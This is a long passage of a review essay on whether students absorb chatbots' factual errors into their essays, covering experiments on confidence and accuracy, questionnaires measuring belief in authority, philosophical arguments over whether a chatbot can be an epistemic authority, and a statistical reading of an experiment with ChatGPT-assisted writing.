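The payments helped a little. Participants who could choose whether to see the AI's advice asked for it less often with payments. In Study 3, they asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payments. With AI available, accuracy rose to between 14% and 17%. But participants with AI still declined to answer only 2% of the questions in Study 2, 8% in Study 3 and 7% in Study 4. At the rates in Study 3, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without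 it.

These people seem to have made a reasonable choice in answering so many questions, given how sure they were, but their confidence was badly mistaken. In Study 2, their average confidence with AI and payments was 73.5, well above the level at which answering pays. A student who cares about their mark could do the same, because wanting to avoid errors helps little if they are confident they have made none. But an essay mark matters much more than 10 cents, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test larger stakes.

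### How the choice of questions shapes the result

Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model would get them wrong. The uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* is white and red, but the model's saved answers described it as blue, as yellow with black trim, and as white with dark blue trim.

The accuracy of the AI's 18 saved answers largely determined how accurate people could be when using it. One answer was acceptable under the study's marking key (that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green), and another was partly acceptable (the white uniform with blue trim). A participant who copied the advice every time would score about 6% on average, or 11% if the markers accepted the white uniform. Participants actually averaged 7% to 11%, which is about what copying would produce.

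A better model would have raised people's scores instead of lowering them. Marcoccia and colleagues also put the questions to newer chatbots in July 2026, and GPT-5.5 got five of the six right by the same marking key. Anyone who copied its answers would have scored 83%, about three times the average for people working alone, and an average confidence of 76 would have been slightly too low. The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% shows what can happen when people accept bad advice, but not that chatbots usually make people less accurate.

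The fall in "I don't know" answers is harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had no obvious way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. If they had usually seen chatbots answer such questions correctly, it was reasonable to expect the same here. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" as much when the advice is usually right, in which case doing so would often be sensible.

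The questions also differed from those in most essays. A student can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen, but they may know enough history to find a claim about 1918 implausible. But students also use chatbots for obscure topics, where they may have about as little basis for judging an answer as these participants had.

These experiments compared people who had access to an AI's answer with people who had none, and did not vary how fluent the answer was. Any suggested answer might therefore have had some effect, even a badly written one or a stranger's guess. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluency may suppress the feeling of uncertainty that normally makes people pause. They also mention two other possibilities, that people trust AI or that having an answer available makes committing to one seem to have fewer downsides. Their results can't distinguish between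 these three explanations.

### Judging one's own work

*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, a 2025 paper from Aalto University in Finland, reports experiments with about 500 people in which those who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done. As the title suggests, people can do better with a chatbot and still misjudge their performance. A student who would get five questions out of ten right alone might get seven right with ChatGPT but believe they got nine, leaving them with more unsuspected errors despite the higher mark.

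AI assistance doesn't always make people overconfident, though. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared 704 people's predicted and actual scores on a final test, in one group without AI and four groups with different AI arrangements. On average, the group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 points out of a possible six, and the group with ordinary AI assistance by 0.53. The differences among the five groups were small enough to be due to chance. The groups also didn't clearly differ in how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones.

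These results don't necessarily contradict the Aalto experiments. People may overrate work they produce with a chatbot without overrating what they have learned from it. The tasks may also have differed in how easily people could see their own mistakes. But it is hard to argue that using AI always makes people overconfident when a study of 704 people found underconfidence.

*Overconfidence without Understanding* tested 102 university students, so it is the most direct evidence here about how students judge their own understanding. It concerns the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand something better than they do. For example, someone may feel they understand how a zip works until they have to explain it.

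The researchers divided the students into three groups and gave them four questions. One group asked a custom version of ChatGPT for explanations, which the researchers had controlled in advance. Another group read the same texts without a chatbot, and a third received no material. The students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote their explanations and then rated them. The gap between the prediction and the later rating was largest in the ChatGPT group. That group's explanations were also less accurate than those of the group that read the texts directly.

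The two groups received the same texts in different ways, so fluent wording can't explain the difference between them. Perhaps asking a question and getting a reply made the students feel that they had worked something out, or they read a chat less carefully than a document. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had only 102 students in three groups. The students were also explaining answers from prepared texts rather than looking for false statements.

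The students became less sure of themselves after trying to write the explanations. Writing an essay in one's own words may have the same effect, but a student who pastes in the chatbot's explanation doesn't find out whether they could have written it.

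## Belief in authority as a reason to accept a claim

Students may also accept a chatbot's answer because of where they think it comes from. Most people believe that the Earth orbits the Sun because they heard it from a teacher or read it in a book, and have never checked the astronomy. Psychologists have long studied how far students treat the word of such a source as a good enough reason to believe a claim. The main questionnaires on this predate ChatGPT, so it isn't obvious whether a student who readily believes professors will also believe a chatbot.

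### From Perry's dualists to three forms of justification

In the 1950s and 1960s, the American psychologist William Perry interviewed Harvard undergraduates, most of them men, throughout college. Many new students had an outlook he called dualism. They assumed that every question had a right answer, that the authorities knew it and that a professor's job was to pass it on. When a professor presented several competing theories, some thought this was an exercise to make them find the right answer themselves. Many later came to think that where experts disagreed, one opinion was no better than another, and some then learned to judge opinions by the evidence.

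Later researchers kept the idea of stages. *Mechanisms of Epistemic Change* (Kerwer and Rosman, 2018) uses a version by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn. In it, absolutists think knowledge is certain, multiplists think it is a matter of opinion, and evaluativists weigh the evidence for competing claims. If the question were where the 1918 influenza began, an absolutist would want the answer, a multiplist would say that historians all have their own theories, and an evaluativist would ask which theory has the best support.

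Stage models place a student at one level for everything. *Justification for knowing in a digitalised landscape* (Ståhl, 2024) traces a rival approach to a 1990 questionnaire by Marlene Schommer, who treated epistemic beliefs as separate dimensions that can develop independently. In 1997 Barbara Hofer and Paul Pintrich proposed four dimensions: how certain knowledge is, how simple it is, what its source is, and what justifies a claim to know something. Perry's dualists would score high on certainty and see authorities as the source of knowledge.

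Justification then received little attention in questionnaires for some years. In 2008 Jeffrey Greene and colleagues argued that it was the properly epistemic part of the scheme and distinguished justification by authority from personal justification. Leila Ferguson and colleagues added justification by multiple sources in 2013. A student could therefore accept a claim about the 1918 pandemic because a lecturer made it, because it fits the student's own ideas, or because several history books agree on it. The false claim about Spain easily fits a student's own ideas, since the name "Spanish flu" seems to confirm it.

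In this scheme, belief in authority has its own scale and is no longer a stage that students leave behind. A student can score high on all three scales.

### How researchers measure it

Students rate how much they agree with a set of statements, and researchers average the ratings for each belief. In *University students' beliefs about science and their relationship with knowledge about science*, Schoor (2023) translated Ferguson and colleagues' items into German and reworded them to cover science in general. Students answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Ståhl adapted the Internet-Specific Epistemic Justification Inventory, which Ivar Bråten and colleagues published in 2019. It has twelve items, four for each form of justification, including authority. Ståhl used a scale from 1 ("totally disagree") to 6 ("fully agree") and calculated an authority score only for students who had answered at least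 three of the four authority items.

The table paraphrases one item of each kind, with the averages and reliabilities from Schoor's sample.

| Form of justification | Item used by Schoor | Internet-specific item | Average in Schoor (1–5) | Reliability in Schoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By authority | I believe a professor who says something in their own field is correct | I check whether the information comes from an expert source | 3.14 | 0.87 |
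| By multiple sources | I have to check various sources before I trust a scientific statement | I compare several websites on the topic | 4.03 | 0.70 |
| Personal | Scientific facts depend only on personal views | I judge whether the information fits what I already know | 2.37 | 0.68 |

Reliability here means how well the items for one belief hang together. Ståhl reports it as Cronbach's alpha, and Schoor as a related measure called McDonald's omega. If all the items vary equally, alpha is

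α = *k* *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. Ståhl's values ran from 0.85 to 0.94, which with four items means average correlations of about 0.58 to 0.80. These are high, but four near-paraphrases of one sentence would also produce a high alpha. Reliability shows that students answer the items consistently, not that the items capture the belief a researcher has in mind.

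The two authority scales measure different things. Schoor's students rated whether they believe experts, while Ståhl's rated whether they check that an author is an expert. A student who trusts a source completely could score low on Ståhl's scale because they see no need to check. Ståhl's students did score lower for information from a public health authority than for posts by a stranger on social media. Two studies using different scales could therefore link "justification by authority" to more errors in one case and fewer in the other without contradicting each other.

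The personal scales differ even more. Someone who thinks scientific facts are a matter of opinion has little basis for rejecting a false statement, but someone who compares a claim with what they already know may well notice that it is false.

### Why deferring to experts is not naive

Belief in authority looks immature in Perry's dualists, and researchers have often treated it as one of the less sophisticated beliefs. But nobody can work out everything alone. In *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*, Hendriks, Mayweg-Paus and colleagues (2020) point out that fully understanding how the coronavirus spreads takes specialist knowledge from several fields, including virology and epidemiology, plus background in biology and chemistry. Kerwer and Rosman therefore see recognising the gaps in one's own knowledge and relying on trustworthy authorities to fill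 them as part of an advanced outlook.

Comparing sources doesn't remove the need for authority either. A student who checks three history books still relies on three historians and will visit few of the archives they used.

Personal justification, the best-known alternative to trusting experts, is often a worse reason to accept a claim. Schoor surveyed 315 German students of psychology, education and teaching before the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested their knowledge of how science works. Students who knew more were less inclined to believe in personal justification (a correlation of −0.33). Their belief in justification by authority was slightly higher, but the correlation of 0.12 was not statistically significant, so the study gives no evidence that students who understand research better believe experts less.

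Justification by authority rose strongly with trust in science. The correlation between the two plain scores was 0.54, and it was 0.67 in a statistical model that allows for measurement error. A standard correction gives a similar answer. Random error in two questionnaires weakens the correlation between them, so researchers divide by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

0.54 ÷ √(0.84 × 0.87) ≈ 0.63

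Schoor concludes that researchers should stop treating belief in authority as a flaw, at least when the authorities are scientists. The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation alone doesn't justify it. Saying that scientists are trustworthy is much the same as saying that professors are believable in their own field, so students' scores on the two would rise together whether or not their trust was wise. The better argument is that people have to rely on experts for most of what they know.

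How useful belief in authority is also depends on the claim. Ståhl contrasts the freezing point of water, which students can safely take as settled, with the question of whether current climate targets are sufficient, on which new findings keep coming in. Most claims in an undergraduate essay on the 1918 pandemic, such as dates, places and death tolls, are closer to the first kind. It is sensible to believe a historian about them, but when ChatGPT makes such a claim, it is hard to know whether it came from a historian.

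### Two predictions about ChatGPT's errors

Suppose a student averages 4.8 out of 5 on Schoor's authority items. She asks ChatGPT for background on the 1918 pandemic, and its answer includes the claim that the disease began in Spain.

If she counts ChatGPT as an authority, she might reason that it has learned from more history books than any lecturer could read, that it explains as clearly as her lecturer does, and that she wouldn't ask her lecturer to prove a date. She then puts the claim about Spain in her essay. A classmate who scores 1.5 sees no reason to believe something merely because a knowledgeable source states it, and is more likely to check it. If students generally think like this, a stronger belief in authority should increase the uptake of ChatGPT's errors.

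A student who believes strongly in authority may count only experts and teachers as authorities. When ChatGPT tells her that the Spanish flu began in Spain, she looks for an expert who supports the claim and finds none. She then reads in the course textbook that the disease got its name from reports in Spain's uncensored newspapers, and she leaves the claim out. Her classmate, who gives little weight to historians, isn't bothered that ChatGPT names none. In this case, a stronger belief in authority should reduce the uptake of incorrect information.

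Both lines of reasoning start from the same belief but differ on whether it applies to ChatGPT. Some students probably think it does. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, describe how a chatbot that takes follow-up questions and calls itself "I" can seem like a partner who understands both the question and the answer. In Bouyzourn and Birch's Edinburgh survey, students who rated ChatGPT as more expert also trusted it more. But questionnaire items about professors can't measure how many students extend their belief in authority to ChatGPT.

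The classmate with little faith in authority complicates the predictions, because he may rely on something other than careful checking. If he goes by what seems right to him, the name "Spanish flu" may immediately convince him that the flu began in Spain. Belief in authority could then be associated with fewer errors simply because relying on intuition is worse.

A student who trusts only experts may still accept the claim about Spain if ChatGPT attributes it to a named historian, even if the historian never made it. Teachers' instructions could have the opposite effect. If a lecturer tells the class to verify whatever a chatbot writes, a student who trusts him has a reason to do so, however expert she finds the chatbot.

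### Can a chatbot be an authority?

Whether students count ChatGPT as an authority is a question for psychologists. Philosophers have been arguing over whether students would be right to.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority. Roughly, a source is an authority for a person on a subject if it is in a much better position to know about that subject, is able and prepared to help the person learn about it, and the person correctly believes this. Authority is therefore relative to the person. A final-year student could be an authority for a first-year student without being an expert, because an expert has to know more than most people in the community. A chatbot might be an authority on the 1918 pandemic for someone who has never studied it, but not for a historian of medicine, and perhaps not for anyone on a subject that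 few people have written about.

Lange thinks some AI systems meet such a standard because they outperform people in certain fields, already give advice as experts do, and often reason in ways that are as hard for outsiders to follow as a specialist's. His main examples are systems for narrow tasks such as reading medical scans, where researchers can measure accuracy against known cases. It is harder to judge whether a general chatbot answering essay questions meets the standard, because its accuracy varies so much from topic to topic.

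Magnus denies that a chatbot could be an authority. He calls its output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning something produced without concern for whether it is true. He argues that a chatbot has a model of how people write about the world, not of the world itself. A language model trained on everything people have written about chess might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer.

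Magnus considers an objection based on Othello-GPT, a model trained on records of Othello games. It appeared to develop an internal representation of the board that nobody had programmed in. He replies that this model was trained only on games, while a chatbot is also trained on Shakespeare's *Othello* and much else, so any model of the board sits inside a much larger model of discourse, where other associations can override it. This seems a good reason to expect occasional lapses, but it doesn't show that they must be frequent, and frequency matters most to a student deciding whether to believe an answer.

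Indifference to truth may not rule out authority. In the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Rico Hauswald replied to Moti Mizrahi, a critic of AI authorities, and asked in his title why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and people believe it because it is usually right. The comparison is limited because a thermometer measures one thing and its owner can test it against another thermometer, whereas a chatbot's accuracy on one topic is weak evidence of its accuracy on the next.

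Sparrow et al. (2025) raise a different objection in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. A textbook has an author and a publisher who can correct it and whose reputations suffer if it is wrong. Nobody takes responsibility for a particular sentence from ChatGPT in the same way. This gives the student who counts only experts and teachers as authorities a principled defence, because who vouches for a claim would matter even if the chatbot were usually accurate. Critics could respond that an accurate source is good evidence whoever is responsible for it. But responsibility also gives people a reason to find and correct mistakes, so it isn't wholly separate from accuracy.

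Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts*, argue that chatbots lack two features of human expertise. Human experts build advanced knowledge on simpler knowledge, so a pianist who can play a sonata can also play a chord, but ChatGPT could solve undergraduate mathematics problems while often failing at simple addition. They add that experts often sense something is wrong when a familiar task suddenly feels difficult, and that chatbots have no such feeling.

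The argument about simple mistakes is weaker now, because Kelly and colleagues' test showed that the best models rarely get an elementary question wrong on any one try. Cash and Oppenheimer themselves expected chatbots to improve and perhaps to overtake human experts.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems aren't experts, however accurate their predictions are, because expertise requires understanding, which these systems lack. They allow that a person who has mastered an AI system can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority. A historian who uses ChatGPT to search for leads might qualify, but a student who pastes in its answer presumably would not, because the student has added nothing that could catch a mistake.

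In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to another critic of the comparison between AI and experts. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also deny that a thing must be either a scientific instrument or an expert. If they are right, many of the arguments about understanding do not refute the comparison, and a student could reasonably defer to ChatGPT on some questions while agreeing that it understands nothing.

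### How far to defer to an authority

Even if ChatGPT is an authority on some topic, a student still has to decide what to do with her own reasons for doubt. According to a view called preemptionism, she should set them aside and adopt the authority's answer. The main argument for it is the authority's track record. Suppose that on true-or-false questions about the pandemic she is right 60% of the time and the chatbot 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the chatbot is right is

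(0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 86%

She will be right 90% of the time if she always defers, but only 75% of the time if she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements.

But people don't disagree at random. If she remembers a lecture on wartime censorship, she is far more likely than usual to be right about how the Spanish flu got its name, so the 60% no longer applies. Lange rejects preemptionism partly because an authority may have missed something the other person knows. He also worries that AI systems give fewer signs of error than people do, since they show no hesitation or self-doubt, although some chatbots now often decline to answer questions they would otherwise get wrong.

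Lange proposes that users treat an AI authority's answer as one reason among others and defer to it by default. They should withhold or reconsider their deference if the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have reasons of their own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

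A student can follow this sensible advice and still adopt the error about Spain. If she has forgotten the lecture and hasn't opened another source, she won't know of any disagreement or have any reasons against the claim. She also may not know how reliable the chatbot is on the history of medicine. The rule works best for people who already know something about the subject or who read more than the chatbot's answer. Consulting several chatbots is a poor substitute, as Magnus notes, and they may all repeat the same popular mistake.

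### Data that would separate the predictions

The simplest test would compare students' belief in authority with the number of incorrect statements in their essays. A positive link would favour the first prediction and a negative one the second, but an overall figure could hide both. Suppose that each extra point on the authority scale adds half an incorrect statement among students who count ChatGPT as an authority and removes half among those who don't. If the two groups are otherwise alike and a share *q* of students belongs to the first, the average effect is

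0.5*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.5

If half the students behave as the first prediction describes, the effect is zero, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that belief in authority makes no difference. If 30% do, the effect is −0.2, which would look like support for the second prediction and hide the students who fit the first.

Researchers therefore need to ask students, before they write their essays, whether they regard ChatGPT as an authority on the topic, and then estimate the link separately for those who do and those who don't. This takes a fairly large sample. If the true correlations were 0.2 in one group and −0.2 in the other, a study would need about 100 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

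Counting both the correct and the incorrect ChatGPT statements that students use is the only way to distinguish general distrust from successful checking. If students who believe in authority simply distrust ChatGPT, they should use fewer statements of both kinds, but if they check its answers against a textbook, they should drop mainly the incorrect ones. A record of the pages students opened would help to confirm that they checked.

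A correlation would not establish the cause, since students who trust experts may also read more or know more history. Changing the belief is difficult. Kerwer and Rosman tried to shift the epistemic beliefs of 185 psychology students by giving them different texts, some with conflicting research findings. In the planned analyses, beliefs changed about as much in the control group, although further analyses suggested that the conflicting findings had a stronger effect on justification beliefs.

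Varying the source would be easier. Researchers could give students the same ten statements, one of them false, and attribute them at random to ChatGPT, a history professor or an anonymous website. Belief in authority should predict greater uptake of statements attributed to the professor. If it predicts uptake from ChatGPT about as strongly, students are extending their belief in experts to the chatbot. They are not doing so if it predicts lower uptake from ChatGPT, as it presumably would from the anonymous website.

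## What students carried into their essays

In *ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info* (2025), Urban, Brom and colleagues gave 98 university students two articles to write from, one by an expert and one generated by ChatGPT. Half of the students wrote alone, and half wrote with help from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers then counted the correct and incorrect information from the articles in the students' own texts. They also measured the students' epistemic beliefs and their metacognitive bias, or how far they overestimated their own performance.

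ChatGPT was both the source of an article that every student received and a writing assistant for half of them. In the influenza example, every student would get one article by a historian and one by ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT article would falsely claim that the disease began in Spain. Half would then write their essays alone and half with ChatGPT-4o. An essay that repeated the claim would count as containing incorrect information from the ChatGPT article.

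The comparison between the two groups tests only the effect of the assistant. It can't show whether students believe ChatGPT more readily than an expert, because everyone had both articles. The result for incorrect information covers only errors from the ChatGPT article, so it wouldn't include a false date that the assistant introduced.

The abstract of *ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info* omits several details that matter for interpreting the results, including the topic, time limit and scoring rules. It also doesn't specify how many incorrect statements the ChatGPT article contained, whether ChatGPT made those mistakes or the researchers planted them, or whether students knew which article came from ChatGPT. If they didn't know, their opinion of ChatGPT could hardly have influenced which statements they took from its article, though their beliefs about knowledge in general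 still could have. The abstract calls the study experimental, which normally means that the researchers randomly chose who got the assistant.

### More correct information with ChatGPT's help

Students who wrote with ChatGPT-4o used more correct information from both articles. The paper gives the size of each difference as Cohen's *d*, which compares the gap between two groups with the usual spread of scores within a group:

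*d* = (average with ChatGPT − average alone) ÷ standard deviation

The value of *d* was 0.64 for the expert article and 0.95 for the ChatGPT article. Suppose students writing alone used an average of six correct statements from an article, with a standard deviation of three. A *d* of 0.64 would then mean about two more statements per essay, and a *d* of 0.95 nearly three more.

The table expresses both values as overlap between the groups. The overlap is calculated as if the scores in each group followed a bell curve of the same width, which is only roughly true of counts.

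| Correct information from | *d* | Plausible range for *d* (95%) | Overlap between the groups | Assisted students above the unassisted average | Chance that a random assisted student used more than a random unassisted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert article | 0.64 | 0.23 to 1.05 | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| ChatGPT article | 0.95 | 0.53 to 1.37 | 63% | 83% | 75% |

These are fairly large effects for education research, but many students writing alone still used more correct information than many who had help. The plausible ranges are wide because the groups were small. The ranges also overlap, so it isn't clear that the assistant helped more with the ChatGPT article than with the expert's. If it did, one reason might be that ChatGPT's article was easier to summarise.

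The increase may have occurred because students who didn't have to write every sentence themselves could cover more material within the tight time limit. If students could paste the articles into ChatGPT-4o, the increase may also partly reflect how well the chatbot summarises, and students may have included statements they hadn't read in either article. Uptake in this group therefore doesn't necessarily reflect what the students believed.

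### Why errors might not have increased

The two groups didn't differ detectably in how much incorrect information they took from the ChatGPT article. This is a little surprising. If the assistant had simply led students to copy more of everything, they would have copied more of the errors too.

ChatGPT-4o may have recognised some false statements and corrected them or left them out. In an essay on the 1918 pandemic, for example, it has a fair chance of giving the correct origin of the name "Spanish flu" even if the article is wrong. Alternatively, students may have used the time they saved to check the article. The article may also have contained so few errors that the count could hardly vary. The group averages don't show which explanation is right, but a record of the students' conversations with ChatGPT-4o might.

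If two essays contain the same number of errors, the one with more correct statements has a lower error rate. Suppose that students writing alone used six correct statements and one incorrect one, while those with help used nine correct statements and one incorrect one. The share of incorrect statements would fall from 14% to 10%. A marker who takes off a point for each false statement would deduct the same amount from both essays, but a reader who picked one statement at random would be less likely to pick a false one from the essay written with help.

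It would be wrong to conclude that the assistant had no effect on errors. With 49 students per group, the standard error of *d* is about

√(2 ÷ 49) ≈ 0.20

when the true difference is small. An observed difference has to be about twice that size, or 0.40, to count as statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference, the researchers needed the true *d* to be about 0.57. They would have missed a true effect of 0.4 about half the time, and one of 0.3 about two times in three.

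An effect of this size could matter in practice. If students writing alone used an average of one incorrect statement each, with a standard deviation of one, a *d* of 0.4 would mean about 40 extra errors in a class of 100 students. The assistant could also have prevented that many errors without the experiment detecting it.

The abstract doesn't report *d* for incorrect information, so it is harder to tell which effect sizes remain plausible. If the two groups' averages were identical, the 95% range would run from about −0.4 to 0.4. If the assisted group used somewhat more incorrect information and the difference just missed significance, the range would extend to nearly 0.8.

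Only a much larger study could rule out all but a small effect. If the true effect were zero, researchers would need about 430 students in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that *d* lies between −0.2 and 0.2. That is nearly nine times as many per group as Urban and colleagues had.

The results also don't establish that the assistant affected correct and incorrect information differently. Only one of the two effects was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that they differed significantly from each other. If the observed *d* for incorrect information was close to zero, it was clearly smaller than the 0.95 for correct information from the same article, but if it was close to 0.4, the gap could be due to chance.

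### Overconfident students used more incorrect information

The researchers then used hierarchical regression to examine differences among students. This is a way to predict an outcome, such as the amount of incorrect information in an essay, from other measures added in steps. *R*² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors account for, from 0% if they don't help at all to 100% if they predict every student's result exactly.

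Metacognitive bias accounted for 10% of the variation in how much incorrect information students used from the ChatGPT article, and 12% of the variation in how much correct information they used from the expert article. More overconfident students used more of the incorrect information and less of the correct information. The abstract reports these links "regardless of the condition", so they weren't limited to students who wrote with ChatGPT-4o.

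The square root of *R*² is the multiple correlation, which is easier to compare with the correlations in other studies. An *R*² of 10% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, and one of 12% to about 0.35. With a correlation of 0.32, about 60% of the students in the more overconfident half would also be in the half that used more incorrect information, compared with 50% if there were no link. The tendency is real, but a teacher who used it to identify students at risk would be wrong about 40% of the time.

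An overconfident student may leave the claim about Spain unchecked and also skim the historian's article that could have corrected it. This would explain both links.

But part of the connection may come from how bias is calculated, because the formula subtracts a student's actual score. If that score depends on the quality of the essay, more correct information raises the score and so lowers the bias, even if confidence has no influence on how students write. Incorrect information that lowers the score would raise the bias.

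Suppose that estimated and actual scores vary equally and have a correlation of ρ. The correlation between bias and the actual score is then

−√((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

If ρ is 0.5, this comes to −0.5, which is stronger than either link in the experiment. The abstract doesn't specify which task the students judged themselves on, so it is hard to know how serious this problem is. The same arithmetic should also have produced a link between bias and correct information from the ChatGPT article, but the abstract doesn't report one, which is some evidence that the arithmetic isn't the whole explanation.

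If students judged their performance on a separate test, the arithmetic would be less of a problem, but reading skill could still explain the link. Poor readers may be overconfident because they don't realise they scored badly on the test, and they may also miss contradictions between the two articles.

### The epistemic beliefs behind the 12%

Epistemic beliefs accounted for 12% of the variation in how much incorrect information students' essays included from the ChatGPT article. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing whether students who trust authority adopt more of ChatGPT's errors. But the abstract doesn't identify the beliefs or give a coefficient, which would show whether a stronger belief went with more errors or fewer.

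*R*² doesn't show the direction of a relationship, because squaring removes the sign. Correlations of +0.35 and −0.35 both give an *R*² of about 12%. The result is therefore consistent with both rival predictions about belief in authority.

Justification by authority might not have contributed at all. Suppose that personal justification had a correlation of 0.25 with incorrect information, that justification by multiple sources had one of −0.24, and that the two beliefs were unrelated to each other. Together they would give

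0.25² + 0.24² ≈ 12%

with nothing left for authority to explain.

Earlier research on reading makes this plausible. Bråten (2013) studied 65 Norwegian tenth-graders who read several documents on a scientific topic. Students who believed in checking claims against multiple sources understood the documents better, and students who believed in justifying scientific claims by personal opinion understood them less well. In Urban and colleagues' experiment, a student who compared the two articles might have noticed that they disagreed, but one who went by personal opinion might not have compared them. However, Bråten's students were teenagers reading before ChatGPT existed, and the study measured comprehension, not how many false statements they repeated.

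It is also unclear from the abstract whether the questionnaire covered beliefs about knowledge in general or, like the survey by Urban and colleagues, beliefs about AI. A link between errors and trust in professors would mean something quite different from one between errors and trust in ChatGPT.

The 12% is probably the share that beliefs accounted for on their own, but it could be the total for a model that already included metacognitive bias. In that case, beliefs would have added only two percentage points to the 10%. With 98 students, an increase that small wouldn't be statistically significant, yet the abstract presents beliefs as related to incorrect information.

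Even so, the 12% is probably a slight overestimate. Adding predictors never lowers *R*², and even unrelated ones usually raise it a little by chance. With 98 students, three irrelevant beliefs would produce an *R*² of about 3% on average. A standard correction for three predictors lowers the 12% to about 9%. Chance alone would still produce an *R*² of 12% or more less than one time in a hundred, so some link between beliefs and errors is probably real.

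The link may also have differed between the two groups. Beliefs could matter more for students who wrote alone, since they chose every statement themselves, or for those with an assistant, since they also had to decide how far to trust it. The experiment was too small to test this well. If the true correlation was 0.1 in one group and 0.5 in the other, a study with 49 students in each group would have only about a 58% chance of detecting the difference.

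### Did the beliefs cause the errors?

The study randomly assigned which students got ChatGPT-4o, so the group comparison can support a causal claim about the assistant. The regressions can't support a causal claim about beliefs, because students already held those when they joined the study.

Prior knowledge could explain part of the link. A student who knows about wartime censorship can reject the claim about Spain whatever she believes about authority, and her knowledge may also have shaped those beliefs. *From initial trust to critical reconstruction* reports interviews with 21 upper secondary students about using generative AI in science. Those who felt more confident in their scientific knowledge were less inclined to trust an answer because it sounded expert. One student accepted fluent explanations of new physics concepts because "I don't have any prior knowledge to tell if it's wrong".

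Schoor's correlation of −0.33 between knowledge about science and belief in personal justification allows a rough estimate of how much knowledge might explain. Suppose that knowledge of the essay topic had the same correlation with whichever belief mattered in Urban and colleagues' experiment, and a correlation of −0.4 with incorrect information. Knowledge alone would then create a correlation of

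−0.33 × −0.4 ≈ 0.13

between the belief and the errors. Among students with equal knowledge, the observed correlation of 0.35 would shrink to

(0.35 − 0.13) ÷ √((1 − 0.33²)(1 − 0.4²)) ≈ 0.25

So a plausible amount of confounding would weaken the link without removing it. To explain the whole link, knowledge would need to correlate at about −0.59 with both the belief and the errors, which seems high for a single cause. But reading skill, interest in the topic and effort could each explain some of the rest. The abstract doesn't mention adjusting for any of these differences.

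Causation could also run the other way if the students filled in the beliefs questionnaire after writing. Someone who had just found that two articles disagreed might come to value comparing sources more. Zdawczyk (2025) tested a similar possibility in *Navigating Climate Change Uncertainty*. About 160 American adults read seven texts on climate change and answered questions that combined them, but their epistemic beliefs didn't measurably change. This makes reverse causation less likely, although Zdawczyk studied beliefs about how certain knowledge is, not about what justifies it.

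A better test of causation is to change students' beliefs and see whether their work changes. *Epistemic Justification in Multiple Document Literacy* (2022) did this with 150 Norwegian student teachers. It randomly assigned each student one of three texts about how to judge information on educational topics. One text recommended relying on personal understanding and practical experience, another on the author's expertise, and the third on a comparison of several sources. All three were refutation texts, which name a common misconception and explain why it is wrong. The students then completed a task involving several documents.

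Zdawczyk describes the effects of this intervention as statistically significant, which suggests that beliefs about justification can influence how students work with sources. The result doesn't show that these beliefs influence whether students adopt a chatbot's errors. Researchers could test this by giving students the same three texts before they write from a ChatGPT article with known mistakes.

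Zdawczyk's own attempt to change how people combine texts was less successful. In an earlier experiment, a short text had shifted adults' beliefs about the certainty of climate science. In a new experiment with 102 adults, Zdawczyk had one group read this text and another read a control text. Everyone then read seven articles on climate change, answered three short essay questions and judged 21 statements as true or false. Each statement drew on a different pair of articles.

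The two groups performed about equally well, with a difference of *d* = 0.13 on the true-or-false statements and −0.09 on the essay questions. If beliefs about knowledge strongly affected how people combine sources, a text that changes those beliefs should have made a bigger difference.

However, this experiment is weak evidence against a causal role for beliefs about authority. Its 95% range for the true-or-false statements ran from about −0.26 to 0.52, so a moderate effect remains possible. The answers to the three essay questions also weren't very consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.51), which makes any effect harder to detect. The participants didn't fill in the beliefs questionnaire again, so there was no direct evidence that the text had changed their beliefs. Zdawczyk also removed the authors' names and credentials from the articles, so participants had few signs of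 authority to respond to.

### Later experiments

No direct replication of the essay experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026, but later experiments have measured how students respond to a chatbot's errors in other kinds of tasks.

For *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave 342 undergraduates in China 24 multiple-choice questions in March and April 2026. The questions tested reasoning, reading of data and judgement of sources. A third of the students worked alone, a third could consult GPT-5.4, and the rest could consult it and also answered questions that prompted them to reflect on its advice. All of them gave a first answer before seeing any advice, and GPT-5.4's final recommendation was wrong on about a third of the questions.

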